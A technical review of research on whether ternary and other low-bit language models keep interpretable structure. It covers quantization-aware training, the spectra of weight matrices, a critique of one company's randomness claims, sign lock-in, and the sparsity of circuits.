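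The weights moved by 10% to 20% at 3 and 4 bits, but by about 40% at 2 bits and below. The 3-bit and 4-bit models came close to full-precision accuracy after about 10 billion tokens. The 2-bit, ternary and binary models needed about 30 billion tokens to level off, and did so at a lower accuracy.

Liu and colleagues hypothesise that QAT works by "compensation" at 3 bits and above, where small adjustments offset the rounding, and by "reconstruction" at lower precision, where the weights form new representations. They put this more strongly in the abstract, writing that at 2 bits or below "the representations change drastically". But their evidence for this is the distance between weights, and they didn't compare any activations or features.

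Even the jump in weight distance could be explained by differences in training. In the main experiments, the models at 2 bits and below trained for 120,000 steps with a starting learning rate of 0.00002, while the 3-bit and 4-bit models trained for 40,000 steps and started at half that rate. The optimizer, AdamW, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The lower-bit models took three times as many steps, each up to twice as large, so their latent weights could travel up to six times as far.

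The formula doesn't specify whether the comparison used the latent or the rounded weights after QAT. If it used the rounded ones, rounding alone could produce most of the pattern. The middle column below shows how far rounding to the best evenly spaced levels moves Gaussian weights without any training.

| | Rounding alone, Gaussian weights | After QAT, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 11% | 10–20% |
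| 3 bits | 20% | 10–20% |
| 2 bits | 35% | about 40% |
| Ternary | 44% | about 40% |
| Binary | 60% | about 40% |

The binary row doesn't follow the pattern in the other rows, and their similarity may be a coincidence. Still, a 40% shift is not enough to show that a model has formed new representations.

### Is it better to start from a full-precision model?

Liu and colleagues also tested how to divide a budget of 100 billion training tokens between full-precision training and QAT. For a 125-million-parameter model, the best split at almost every bit width was about 90% full precision followed by 10% QAT. This split beat both low-bit training from scratch and full-precision training followed by simple rounding.

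The method also works well on larger models. A ternary version of Llama 3 8B averaged 69.0 on five reasoning benchmarks after 30 billion tokens of QAT, compared with 74.6 for the original. Hugging Face's earlier conversion of the same model reached 65.6 after 100 billion tokens.

However, the comparison with training from scratch may be unfair. The appendix gives a starting learning rate of 0.0025 for full-precision training and 0.0001 for low-bit training, which is 25 times lower. The lower rate is reasonable for adjusting a finished model but probably much too low for training a new one. BitNet's developers found that ternary training from scratch needs a higher learning rate than 16-bit training.

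If the finding holds up anyway, developers have a good reason to convert full-precision models instead of training ternary models natively. Most ternary models would then start with features that formed in full precision, and interpretability researchers would mainly need to know what happens to those features during QAT.

### How can weights move without changing the activations?

Weights can change a lot with little effect on the output, because real inputs are concentrated in a few directions. Suppose a layer has the weights (1, 1), and its two inputs are almost always nearly equal. Changing the weights to (1.4, 0.6) shifts each by 40%, but on the input (3, 2.9) the output only changes from 5.90 to 5.94.

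A small change in weights can also have a large effect on the output. The weights (1, −1) give 0 on the input (10, 10), but changing each weight by 10%, to (1.1, −0.9), raises the output to 2. So the distance between two models' weights is a poor guide to how much their representations differ, whether that distance is small or large.

Comparing weights makes even less sense for models with separate training runs. If two neurons swap places and take their connections with them, many weights change but the network computes exactly the same thing. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) deals with this by using linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange the same tokens. If X and Y are the two models' activations, with one row per token and each column centred on zero, then

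CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose one model puts two tokens at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the other puts them at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Then CKA is 4 / (2 × 2) = 1, the highest possible score, because the second arrangement is just a rotation of the first. A high score still doesn't reveal which particular features the models share.

Zhou and colleagues measured CKA on the rounded Llama 3.1 8B models discussed earlier. Each layer still resembled its full-precision counterpart at 4 bits, but there was almost no resemblance at 2 bits. They also used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which word the model would predict at that point. The correct answer to a factual question emerged in the middle and later layers of the 4-bit model, though sometimes too weakly to become the top prediction,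 and never emerged in the 2-bit model.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the 2-bit model needs "structural reconstruction", for example by fine-tuning. This suggests that QAT at 2 bits has much more damage to repair, but it doesn't show that QAT builds new representations, as ParetoQ hypothesizes. The latent weights are still the original ones when QAT begins, so training might bring the old representations back instead. Measuring CKA between the original model and a finished 2-bit QAT model would help to settle this.

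### Does QAT lead back to the original model?

A theory of QAT gives some reason to expect a return. Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, picture the loss as a valley with a broad, flat floor and steep walls. Full-precision training leaves the model on the floor, and coarse rounding moves it onto a wall. QAT measures the gradient at the rounded weights, where the slope of the wall pushes the model back down. Full-precision training doesn't provide this push because it measures the gradient on the flat floor.

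They prove that the rounded model returns to the floor under certain assumptions about the valley and the rounding. In tests on 2-bit image classifiers, QAT also did better than using the same training budget in full precision and rounding afterward. A model that returns to the same valley floor could plausibly keep many of its old features, although the experiments measured loss, not features. Their only language model experiment, which they ran once, used a 213-million-parameter model with 4-bit weights, so it doesn't cover the range where ParetoQ reports reconstruction.

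In *Beyond Shadow Weights*, a later paper by an overlapping team, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied QAT to Qwen2.5-0.5B with the weight levels −1, 0 and +1. They call this 2-bit, but it is ternary as this report uses the term. They tracked the model's loss with its rounded weights and also the loss it would have if it used its latent weights directly.

| | Before QAT | After QAT |
|---|---|---|
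| Loss with rounded weights | 16.75 | 5.92 |
| Loss with latent weights | 2.99 | 26.68 |

Guessing uniformly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12, so the latent weights ended up far worse than guessing. They had stopped working as a language model while the rounded weights improved. Even a correct comparison of these latent weights with the original model would reveal little about the features of the model that people run.

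The rounded model's loss of 5.92 is still well above the original 2.99, so this run doesn't show what solution a successful conversion would reach. The latent and rounded weights may stay closer together in some natively trained models. Nargund and Shukla report that TernaryLM's latent weights clustered tightly around the three ternary values by the end of training.

### Has anyone looked inside a natively ternary language model?

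There seems to be no published study that applies the standard tools (SAEs, linear probes, the logit lens, activation patching or CKA) to a natively ternary language model, such as BitNet, TriLM, Falcon-E or TernaryLM. An informal experiment may exist in a forum post or a model repository. The SAE experiment in *monosemanticity and quantization* used low-bit models made by rounding a finished one, so it doesn't test the effect of low-bit training.

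In the closest thing to a probe, Nargund and Shukla froze the trained TernaryLM and trained a small classifier on top of it for each of three language tasks. Each classifier had a nonlinear hidden layer of 768 units, so it could use information that a linear probe would miss.

| | TernaryLM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Do two sentences mean the same? (F1) | 82.47 | 82.31 |
| Is a film review positive? (accuracy) | 88.92 | 91.12 |
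| Is a sentence grammatical? (Matthews correlation, × 100) | 47.23 | 51.32 |

In the first result, TernaryLM barely beats a classifier that always answers "yes". About two thirds of the sentence pairs in that test mean the same thing, so such a classifier has a precision of about 0.67 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of about 80. This makes the result less impressive than the difference in training data suggests, with TernaryLM having learned from only 12.9 million tokens and DistilBERT from 3.3 billion.

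The film review result is better evidence that the ternary model's activations contain useful information, because always giving the same answer would score only about 50%. But a classifier can do fairly well on reviews using individual words like "dull" and "wonderful", and TernaryLM's word embeddings are in full precision. Running the same test on an untrained copy of the network would show how much the ternary layers contribute.

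Nargund and Shukla suggest that the grammar score is the furthest behind because fine distinctions need more precise representations. They don't report scores for the otherwise identical 32-bit model on any of these tasks, so we can't tell whether the ternary weights are responsible. A model trained only on simple children's stories might do poorly on unusual grammar at any precision.

Researchers can study open ternary models. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 2B4T is open, and *Scaling Laws and Efficient Inference for Ternary Language Models* introduces Spectra-1.1, an open family of TriLMs trained on up to 1.2 trillion tokens. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites several newer ternary models, including deepgrove's 20-billion-parameter Maple.

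The original Spectra suite, which has matched pairs of TriLMs and FloatLMs, is probably the best place to start. A researcher could run the same text through both models in a pair, fit new probes for the same properties and calculate CKA layer by layer. The comparison would also need a second FloatLM trained with a different random seed. A CKA of 0.7 between a TriLM and a FloatLM could be normal variation between training runs, but if the two FloatLMs scored 0.9, it would be evidence that ternary training had changed the representations.

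## Do the weight matrices of low-bit models look random?

In April 2026 the company Divinci AI reported that the weight matrices of BitNet, a natively ternary language model, look statistically random while those of full-precision models don't. It took this to mean that low-precision training dissolves a network's internal structure. But the low-bit figures are above the random level, and the full-precision figure is probably wrong.

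### Singular values and var@64

A matrix usually stretches some input directions more than others. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples vectors along the first axis and leaves vectors along the second unchanged. The stretch factors, 3 and 1, are its singular values. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular outputs, and the singular values are the stretch factors along those directions. A matrix has as many singular values as its smaller dimension, so a 2,560-by-6,912 matrix has 2,560.

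The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, which people loosely call the variance. In the small example the squares are 9 and 1, so the first direction holds 90% of the variance. Divinci AI's measure, var@64, is the share held by the 64 largest singular values. If *d* is the smaller dimension,

var@64 = (s₁² + … + s₆₄²) / (s₁² + … + s_d²)

The share of variance in a matrix's top 64 directions is 1 if they hold all of it. The share is lowest, at 64/*d*, when the matrix stretches every direction equally. For the MLP matrices of BitNet b1.58 2B4T, where *d* is 2,560, this minimum is 0.025.

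### What would a random matrix score?

A random matrix doesn't stretch every direction equally, because some directions come out stronger by chance. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes how much they vary. Suppose the entries of a *d*-by-*D* matrix are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and *D* is the larger dimension. Divide each squared singular value by *D*σ², so that the results average 1, and call them λ. In a large matrix, the density of λ is

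p(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πqλ)

where q = d/D and λ± = (1 ± √q)². Almost no values fall outside the range from λ₋ to λ₊.

For BitNet's MLP matrices, q is 2,560/6,912 ≈ 0.37, so λ runs from 0.15 to 2.59. Divinci AI counted the entries in these matrices and found about 40% zeros, 30% −1s and 30% +1s, which gives a variance of 0.6. A random matrix with the same mixture would have singular values between about 25 and 104.

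None of the 64 largest squared singular values can exceed λ₊ times the average, so the random share has a ceiling:

random var@64 ≤ (64/d)(1 + √q)²

For BitNet the ceiling is 0.025 × 2.59 ≈ 0.065. The full law gives a slightly lower figure, about 0.061.

The law holds for Gaussian, binary and ternary entries, as long as they are independent and have the same variance. But a ternary matrix doesn't have to look random. If all its rows are the same, it has only one nonzero singular value, and var@64 is 1. So a low var@64 for a ternary model would reflect something about how its weights were produced, not just the number format.

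### What did Divinci AI report?

*When the Circuit Dissolves*, a post on Divinci AI's blog, reports a var@64 of 0.82 to 0.87 for four models that it labels fp16. BitNet averages 0.111, with layers ranging from 0.079 to 0.147, and Bonsai 8B, a binary model from Prism ML, scores 0.093. The company gives the random level as about 0.09 and concludes that the low-bit matrices match it.

Later that month, the company measured three large mixture-of-experts models, expecting scores of 0.80 to 0.90. Kimi K2 scored 0.094, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.108 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.065. It reported that its prediction had failed, then widened its claim from 1-bit training to any training below 16 bits.

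The post offers three explanations. Concentrated weights may be a by-product of full-precision training that a language model doesn't need. Low-bit models may spread information evenly across directions, so their structure appears in activations instead. Or the structure may still be in the weights, in a form that singular values don't show. The company couldn't tell which explanation was right. The post's claims about stages of processing and failed edits depend on other measurements.

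Mooring (2026) is more cautious in *Kimi-K2-Instruct Vindex*, a model card from the same company. Mooring suggests that low-precision updates may be unable to build up the strong directions found in other models, but says this mechanism is untested and calls the result a hypothesis rather than causal proof.

### Are the low-bit matrices at the random level?

The random level depends on a matrix's shape, so 0.09 cannot apply to all these models. The table compares the reported scores with the ceiling for each shape. The expert sizes come from Divinci AI's *kimi-k2-instruct-vindex* (2026) and *deepseek-v4-pro-vindex* (2026).

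| Model | Matrix size | Random ceiling | Reported var@64 | Reported ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 2,560 × 6,912 | 0.065 | 0.111 | 1.7 |
| Bonsai 8B | 4,096 × 12,288 | 0.039 | 0.093 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K2, one expert | 2,048 × 7,168 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one expert | 3,072 × 7,168 | 0.057 | 0.065 | 1.1 |

All four scores are above the ceiling, and the exact random values are 5% to 7% below it. Even BitNet's lowest-scoring layer, at 0.079, is above its ceiling of 0.065. Scores vary very little between random matrices this large, so these gaps aren't sampling noise.

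The models also rank differently in the table. Divinci AI says DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the lowest score it had measured, but most of the difference between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2 comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's larger experts. Mooring's card gives an even lower score, 0.037, for Kimi K2's first layer, an ordinary MLP without experts. The smaller dimension of that layer's matrix is 7,168, so its random ceiling is at most 4 × 64/7,168 ≈ 0.036, and even this lowest raw score is above random.

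The figure of 0.09 can't come from the Marchenko-Pastur law for a matrix with 128 columns, although the post's reference list gives that as its source. Such a matrix has at most 128 nonzero singular values, so the largest 64 must hold at least half the variance. If the matrix were random and had 4,096 rows, they would hold about 57%. The figure does fit the smaller MLP matrices of Gemma 4 E2B, one of the four models in the high-scoring group. Those matrices are 1,536 by 6,144 and have a ceiling of 0.094.

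Bonsai's excess seems to be spread over many directions. According to the post, its largest singular value is only about 1.2 times its 200th. If the top 64 hold 9.3% of the variance, they average 0.145% each, so the largest holds at least that much and each of the next 136 holds at least 0.145%/1.2² ≈ 0.1%. The top 200 would then hold more than a fifth of the variance, compared with about 11% in a random matrix of that size.

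Some of this excess may not be meaningful, because the spectrum widens when some rows have fewer zeros or larger scales than others, even if every sign is random. Shuffling the entries within each row would keep those differences and remove most other structure. Any resulting drop in var@64 would measure how much of the excess comes from the arrangement of the weights.

### Can 64 directions really hold 85% of the variance?

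*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), which studied one of the same models, contradicts the full-precision figure. It compared the spectra of weight matrices from BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B with Marchenko-Pastur curves of the same variance as each matrix. In the tenth block of Llama 3.1 8B, the down-projection (the MLP matrix that writes back to the residual stream) had no singular values below the range expected for a random matrix.

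If var@64 were 0.85, some of this matrix's singular values would have to fall below the random range. The matrix is 4,096 by 14,336, so the range starts at (1 − √0.286)² ≈ 0.22 times the average squared singular value. If 64 singular values held 85% of the variance, the other 4,032 would share 15%. Their squares would average 0.15 × 4,096/4,032 ≈ 0.15 times the overall average, so many would be well below 0.22. With nothing below the range, var@64 could be at most about 0.79, and only if every other singular value were at the bottom of the range. This covers one layer of one model, but Divinci AI claims that the pattern holds for the down-projections of every full-precision transformer it has tested.

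Divinci AI's documents don't explain how it calculated 0.85. The documentation for its analysis tool, *LARQL*, covers extracting, querying and editing weights but doesn't describe a var@64 calculation. Mooring's card names a separate script for mixture-of-experts models, but the high scores come from ordinary dense models. Many programs save time by calculating only the largest singular values, and dividing by the total of those values instead of the full total could produce such a score by accident. If a program kept the top 75 and they were about equal, the top 64 would appear to hold 64/75 ≈ 85% of the total. There's no evidence that Divinci AI made this mistake, but publishing all the singular values for one matrix would rule it out.

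The company's records for its main reference model also conflict. Mooring's card gives Gemma 4 E2B a var@64 of 0.041, slightly below the lowest possible value for that model, 64/1,536 ≈ 0.0417. Divinci AI's *The Architecture Every Language Model Converges To* reports the same number for a different measure, the variance of the model's neuron activations. The company calls that variance "layer temperature", and the card uses the same name for var@64, so someone probably copied the wrong figure.

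The label "bf16" is doubtful for this model. Divinci AI's *Gemma 4 e2b* lists a 4-bit file as the source of the model's published weight index. If the company measured the same file, its full-precision reference had already been rounded to 4 bits. This probably doesn't explain the 0.85, because rounding to 4 bits changes a spectrum only slightly.

### What else differs between the models?

Divinci AI argues that training precision determines the spectrum and that rounding a finished model preserves it, but several of its own models don't fit.

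Kimi K2 is the most important exception. Moonshot AI used fp8 weights only for the release, although the card describes the model as trained natively in fp8. If its spectrum is nearly random, then training with 16-bit arithmetic can also produce a nearly random spectrum, which counts against the claim. The optimizer may also matter. According to NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, Moonshot AI trained the model with Muon, which adjusts each update so that its singular values are nearly equal. At any precision, the sum of many such updates could plausibly have a flatter spectrum than the more common AdamW would produce.

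Bonsai 8B is a problem for the opposite reason. The blog post calls it natively trained but also says it came from a higher-precision checkpoint, and Divinci AI's overview of its models lists it as quantized after training. Under the company's rule, it should have kept the spectrum of Qwen3-8B, which is in the high-scoring group.

The two scores look inconsistent on a rough calculation. Rounding Gaussian weights to their signs keeps about 64% of their power. If 64 directions held 85% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, they should hold around 0.64 × 0.85 ≈ 0.54 after binary rounding, assuming the errors spread evenly. Bonsai scores 0.093, so either the conversion changed most of each matrix or the 0.85 is wrong.

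The company places two models with low-precision weights, Ministral-3B and gpt-oss-120b, in the structured group. It attributes Ministral-3B's fp8 weights to rounding after training. gpt-oss-120b has MXFP4 experts, but OpenAI applied that format only in post-training, so the model could fit a rule about pretraining precision. By the same reasoning, however, Kimi K2 should fit it too.

The published evidence for gpt-oss is the growth of the largest singular value from 111 in the first layer to 13,056 in the last, not a var@64 score. Doubling every entry of a matrix doubles its largest singular value but doesn't change var@64, the share held by the top 64 singular values. The growth could therefore reflect larger weights in later layers, with no change in how concentrated the singular values are.

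The low-scoring fp8 and 4-bit models are all mixtures of experts, while the four models on the chart of high scores are dense. Each expert is smaller than a typical dense MLP and learns from only some of the tokens, which could affect its spectrum. The company also measured the down-projection of Kimi K2 the first time and the gate projection (a matrix that reads from the residual stream) the second. The two have the same random level because swapping rows and columns doesn't change the singular values. But Staats and colleagues found that some types of matrix can deviate from randomness much more than others in the same model.

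Mooring's card raises one more doubt about Kimi K2. The fp8 file gives each 128-by-128 block of weights its own scale. The card reports a check on these scales, but its argument that they can't affect var@64 holds only when one scale applies to the whole matrix. Separate scales for separate blocks can change var@64. Suppose a matrix stretches two directions by 3 and 1, and the 3 comes from a block's scale. Without the scales both factors are 1, and the first direction's share of the variance falls from 90% to 50%. So omitting the scales would make the spectrum look flatter than it is. The card for the second measurement describes decoding the fp8 weights first, so that measurement's score of 0.094 may not have this problem.

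A fair test would measure the same type of matrix in a matched pair of TriLM and FloatLM models. It would also compare each matrix with a shuffled copy of itself, which gives the correct random baseline without a formula.

### Are full-precision weights structured?

In full-precision models, some weight matrices look almost entirely random, while others have informative singular values outside a random-looking bulk. Staats and colleagues followed Pythia from initialization, when its matrices matched the Marchenko-Pastur law for random matrices, to the end of training. Query matrices, which help determine which tokens an attention layer looks at, developed many singular values above the random range. Attention-output matrices, which add the result of attention to the residual stream, stayed close to random.

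To find out whether the outliers carried information, they compared the input directions that belong to a matrix's singular values with the main directions in which the activations entering that matrix vary. For each input direction, they recorded the largest dot product with any of the activation directions. In BERT's 768 dimensions, chance alone would give roughly 0.1.

In BERT's tenth up-projection (another MLP matrix), the overlap was above 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and much lower in the middle. So the singular values outside the random range corresponded to directions that the activations used. In Pythia's attention-output matrix at the same depth, which had no outliers, the overlap was negligible.

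var@64 ignores the small outliers, but they matter. Suppose a matrix has 1,000 singular values, of which ten are close to 0 and the rest are about 10. Those ten add almost nothing to the variance, but they correspond to input directions that the matrix has learned to suppress. Staats and colleagues found that removing BERT's smallest singular values did little harm before fine-tuning on a task but considerable harm afterward. In Pythia, the directions with the smallest singular values began to overlap with the activations only late in training.

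The random-looking bulk can be important too. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) split the attention matrices of 11 full-precision models into outliers and bulk. They then removed 7,013 bulk singular values from the value matrices of Llama 3 8B, which determine what information attention moves. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.0% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. In Llama 2 7B, removing 186,273 bulk singular values from all four types of attention matrix cut MMLU accuracy from 45.8% to 32.9%.

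Their outlier counts are less reliable. They report an average of 1,519 outliers in each query matrix of Llama 2 7B, holding 88% of the variance. But they estimate the noise level from the median squared singular value in a way that puts the cutoff too low for square matrices. If they used the standard formula for the edge, a purely random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would have about 1,290 "outliers" holding 72% of the variance. Most of the 1,519 are therefore not evidence of learning. The damage from deleting bulk values doesn't depend on the exact cutoff, since a higher cutoff would only place more of the spectrum in the bulk.

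### Why do learned signs look random?

A binary weight is only a sign and a ternary weight is a sign or a zero, so the signs of full-precision weights are a natural comparison. In *Sign Lock-In*, Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) separated weight matrices into signs and magnitudes. For example, the row (0.9, −0.2, −1.1) has the signs (1, −1, −1) and the magnitudes (0.9, 0.2, 1.1). The matrices came from an image classifier, a vision MLP and the language model TinyLlama 1.1B, all trained without low-bit weights.

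The singular values of the sign matrices closely followed those of random matrices of +1s and −1s. A few directions approximated the magnitudes much better than the signs. The original matrices behaved more like their signs than their magnitudes, which is also inconsistent with 64 directions holding 85% of the variance.

The test could still have missed some structure. It measured the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and 10 unusually large singular values out of 1,000 would change that gap by only about 0.01. It also sampled smaller square blocks, where a pattern that spans the whole matrix is harder to detect. So the result rules out strongly concentrated signs, but not a few informative outliers like those Staats and colleagues found in complete weight matrices.

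Sakai and Ichikawa then trained a small transformer from scratch and compared the signs of its weights with their initial signs. About half would have differed if the final signs were unrelated to the initial ones, but the actual share stayed well below half. The signs looked random mainly because they were random at initialization and training did not change most of them.

Their explanation is that a weight can change sign only by passing through zero, and most weights rarely get that close. They count a flip when a weight moves from clearly positive to clearly negative or the reverse. Let *h* be the probability that a weight ever gets close to zero after moving away from it, and *g* an upper limit on the probability that it returns after moving away again. Then, apart from a small allowance for unusually large updates,

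P(at least k flips) ≤ h × g^(k−1)

If *h* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.05, at most 10% of weights ever flip sign and at most 0.5% flip twice. The fitted values of both *h* and *g* fell as model size increased from about 30 million to over 10 billion weights, so larger models should keep a larger share of their initial signs.

In another experiment, Sakai and Ichikawa initialized the weights with a low-rank pattern of signs and discouraged them from approaching zero during training. The trained signs kept much of the pattern. Depending on the settings, sign flips became rare while perplexity rose by only about one point. The spectrum of a trained sign matrix can therefore depend more on initialization than on what the network learned.

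This offers a simpler explanation for BitNet's low var@64. If its latent weights also keep most of their initial signs, rounding them to ternary values would produce a matrix that looks nearly random, even if training had changed many of the magnitudes. But Sakai and Ichikawa didn't test any low-bit models, and they find that the learning rate strongly affects how many signs persist. BitNet's developers used an unusually high learning rate. Comparing a ternary model's signs before and after training would show whether lock-in happens there too.

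### What happens when the signs themselves are trained?

The closest evidence comes from small binary add-ons to language models. *BQ-LoRA* (Park and Lee, 2026) rounded full-precision Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 models to 4 bits and froze them, then fine-tuned each model with a pair of small binary matrices added to every attention matrix. The signs in these binary matrices came from latent weights, as in BitNet.

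The largest singular values of 960 trained sign matrices from four 7-billion-parameter models were all within 5% of the average for random sign matrices of the same shape, and within 0.1% on average. Between 49.9% and 50.1% of the signs were positive.

The matrices had nonetheless learned something. On Qwen2.5 7B, the training loss fell from 1.34 after 200 steps to 1.18 after 3,000. The tuned model averaged about 66.5 on six benchmarks, compared with 63.7 for a model with ordinary 16-bit add-ons. On Llama 2 7B, the binary version scored about 41.8, slightly below the 16-bit version's 42.6.

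Park and Lee's data also support a modest version of Divinci AI's idea. They measured how evenly each add-on spread its effect across 16 directions with the participation ratio:

PR = (s₁ + … + s₁₆)² / (s₁² + … + s₁₆²)

The score is 16 if all the singular values are equal and 1 if only one is above zero. On Qwen2.5 7B, the binary add-ons scored 15.9 and the 16-bit ones 8.1. Both kinds of add-on used the same base model and fine-tuning data, so this is a much better comparison than one between BitNet and Gemma.

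But the two kinds of add-on started differently. In the 16-bit version, one of the two matrices starts at zero, so everything in their product comes from training. The binary version starts with two full matrices of random signs and a shared scale that grows from zero, so much of the flatness may be left over from those signs. The comparison also covers only narrow matrices, with one dimension of 16. Random matrices that narrow have nearly equal singular values anyway, so the comparison can't show how flat the spectrum of a whole ternary MLP would be.

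### Can random-looking weights carry readable features?

A matrix with a completely flat spectrum can preserve every feature. For example, all the singular values of a rotation are 1, and a probe refitted after the rotation would read every feature as well as before. A matrix with a more concentrated spectrum could preserve less, because it shrinks some directions and may lose the features stored there.

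Meaningful neurons can also form a matrix that looks random. Suppose each of BitNet's 6,912 neurons in a layer detects its own feature, and the features point in unrelated directions. A row of 2,560 ternary weights with 60% nonzero has a length of √1,536 ≈ 39. An input of length 1 along that row has a dot product of 39 with it, while one in an unrelated direction typically has a dot product of about 0.8, so each neuron is highly selective. But if the rows are unrelated to each other, as they would be in superposition with nearly random directions, the whole matrix still follows the Marchenko-Pastur law.

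A learned connection can be strong without producing an outlier. Suppose training adds to a random matrix a link of strength θ from one input direction to one output direction. In a large *d*-by-*D* matrix, the link produces a singular value above the random range only if

θ > σ(dD)^¼

For BitNet's dimensions and a variance of 0.6, the threshold is about 50. An input of length 1 along the learned direction could produce an output of 45 along the matching direction, where the random part typically contributes 0.8. Anyone who knew which directions to test would easily see the link, but it wouldn't appear as an outlier among the singular values because 45 is below the threshold.

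Networks can work even when some of their layers are random. Mordido, Van keirsbilck and Keller (2021), in *Compressing 1D Time-Channel Separable Convolutions using Sparse Random Ternary Matrices*, noticed that a trained ternary matrix in a speech network looked much like a random one. They replaced many of these matrices with fixed random ternary ones and trained only the other layers. With random layers, a small network that recognises spoken commands scored 97.07%, compared with 97.21% for the original. A deeper version, also with random layers, scored 97.41% with the same number of trained weights as the original.

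On the harder task of transcribing speech, they kept such layers fixed at their random values in 6 of a network's 15 blocks, which halved the number of trained weights. The share of wrong words rose from 3.90% to 4.93%, but the activations passing through the random layers still contained most of the information needed to recognise the words. An analysis of only those layers' weights would correctly find nothing learned, but it would not show what the activations represent.

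Full-precision language models show a similar contrast between weights and activations. Yu and Wu (2023), cited by Staats and colleagues, found that transformer activations often lie mostly in a few directions while the weight matrices do not. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* reports that one direction controls subject-verb agreement in six models, including a Llama 3.1 model. Reversing that direction during generation switches singular and plural throughout the text.

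A flat spectrum limits what researchers can do with the weights alone. If a matrix has no dominant directions, a summary of its top 64 directions leaves out most of the matrix, and low-rank compression will damage it. Researchers would need to run text through the model to see which directions matter. Activations can concentrate in a few directions even when the weights don't, so BitNet's low var@64 is a good reason to test probes and SAEs on its activations, but not to expect them to fail.

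## Can circuits and facts still be located in a low-bit model?

So far there is no good evidence that ternary weights make a network's circuits easier to find, or that low-bit training makes them harder to find. Many ternary weights are exactly zero, and a zero weight is a missing connection, but ternary models have far too few zeros to simplify their wiring. Low-bit training could spread each function over so many weights that no single part matters much, but the claim that nothing can be located in low-bit models rests mainly on one company's tests of a binary model.

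### Circuits in networks that are almost all zeros

Missing connections can make circuits much easier to locate if there are enough of them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code at OpenAI. After every optimizer step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept during the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

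The team then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they trained on-off switches, one for every neuron, attention channel and point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switching a unit off fixes its activation at its average value. The training penalised both errors and circuit size, so it favoured small circuits that still did the task.

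At the same pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models. Switching off only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has only nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

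Another circuit determines whether a list is nested by averaging an open-bracket signal over the text so far. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so the circuit implied that the model would make errors on long lists. The full network did make these errors, which is much better evidence for the circuit than a plausible diagram. Ordinary models of similar ability made them too.

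Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights shrank its circuits but worsened its predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues say it is still hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to train a finished model further so that only its attention becomes sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a GPT-2 example in which 9 attention heads explained the model's behaviour after this training, compared with 61 before.

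### Do ternary models have enough zeros?

BitNet b1.58 2B4T has a higher share of zeros than the 31% expected for Gaussian weights. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026), from Microsoft Research, reports 42.3% across all ternary layers, close to Divinci AI's count of 40%. In TernaryLM, Nargund and Shukla found 48% to 55% zeros in the early layers, 60% to 62% in the middle layers and 45% to 52% in the late layers.

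The number of connections that remain matters more than these percentages. The table shows how many remain in the models' MLP blocks. The last row shows how many would remain if BitNet's matrices were as sparse as those of the sparsest OpenAI models.

| | Zeros | Inputs to one neuron, per matrix | Neurons that write to one residual-stream channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 42.3% | 1,477 of 2,560 | 3,988 of 6,912 |
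| TernaryLM, sparsest layers | 62% | 292 of 768 | 778 of 2,048 |
| BitNet's size, one weight in 1,000 | 99.9% | about 3 | about 7 |

The difference grows when a signal passes through two matrices. If BitNet's zeros are scattered at random, the number of neurons that connect a given input channel to a given output channel is about

6,912 × 0.577² ≈ 2,300

If only one weight in 1,000 were nonzero, an average of 6,912 × 0.001² ≈ 0.007 neurons would connect each input channel to each output channel, so most pairs of channels would have no neuron between them. Someone tracing a signal through BitNet's MLP would have to consider thousands of routes.

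The zeros also come about differently. The OpenAI models have a limit on the number of connections, so a new connection has to displace an existing one, which discourages spreading a concept over many neurons. BitNet has no such limit.

Ternary rounding may make the important connections harder to pick out. In a Gaussian row, the 31% of weights that become zero hold only 1.6% of the squared length, so those connections were already weak. The largest 10% of weights hold 44%. After rounding, all the nonzero weights have the same size, so if 42.3% of the row is zero, any 10% of the weights hold at most 10/57.7 ≈ 17%. To simplify a neuron by keeping only its strongest inputs, a researcher would at least have to look at the activations too.

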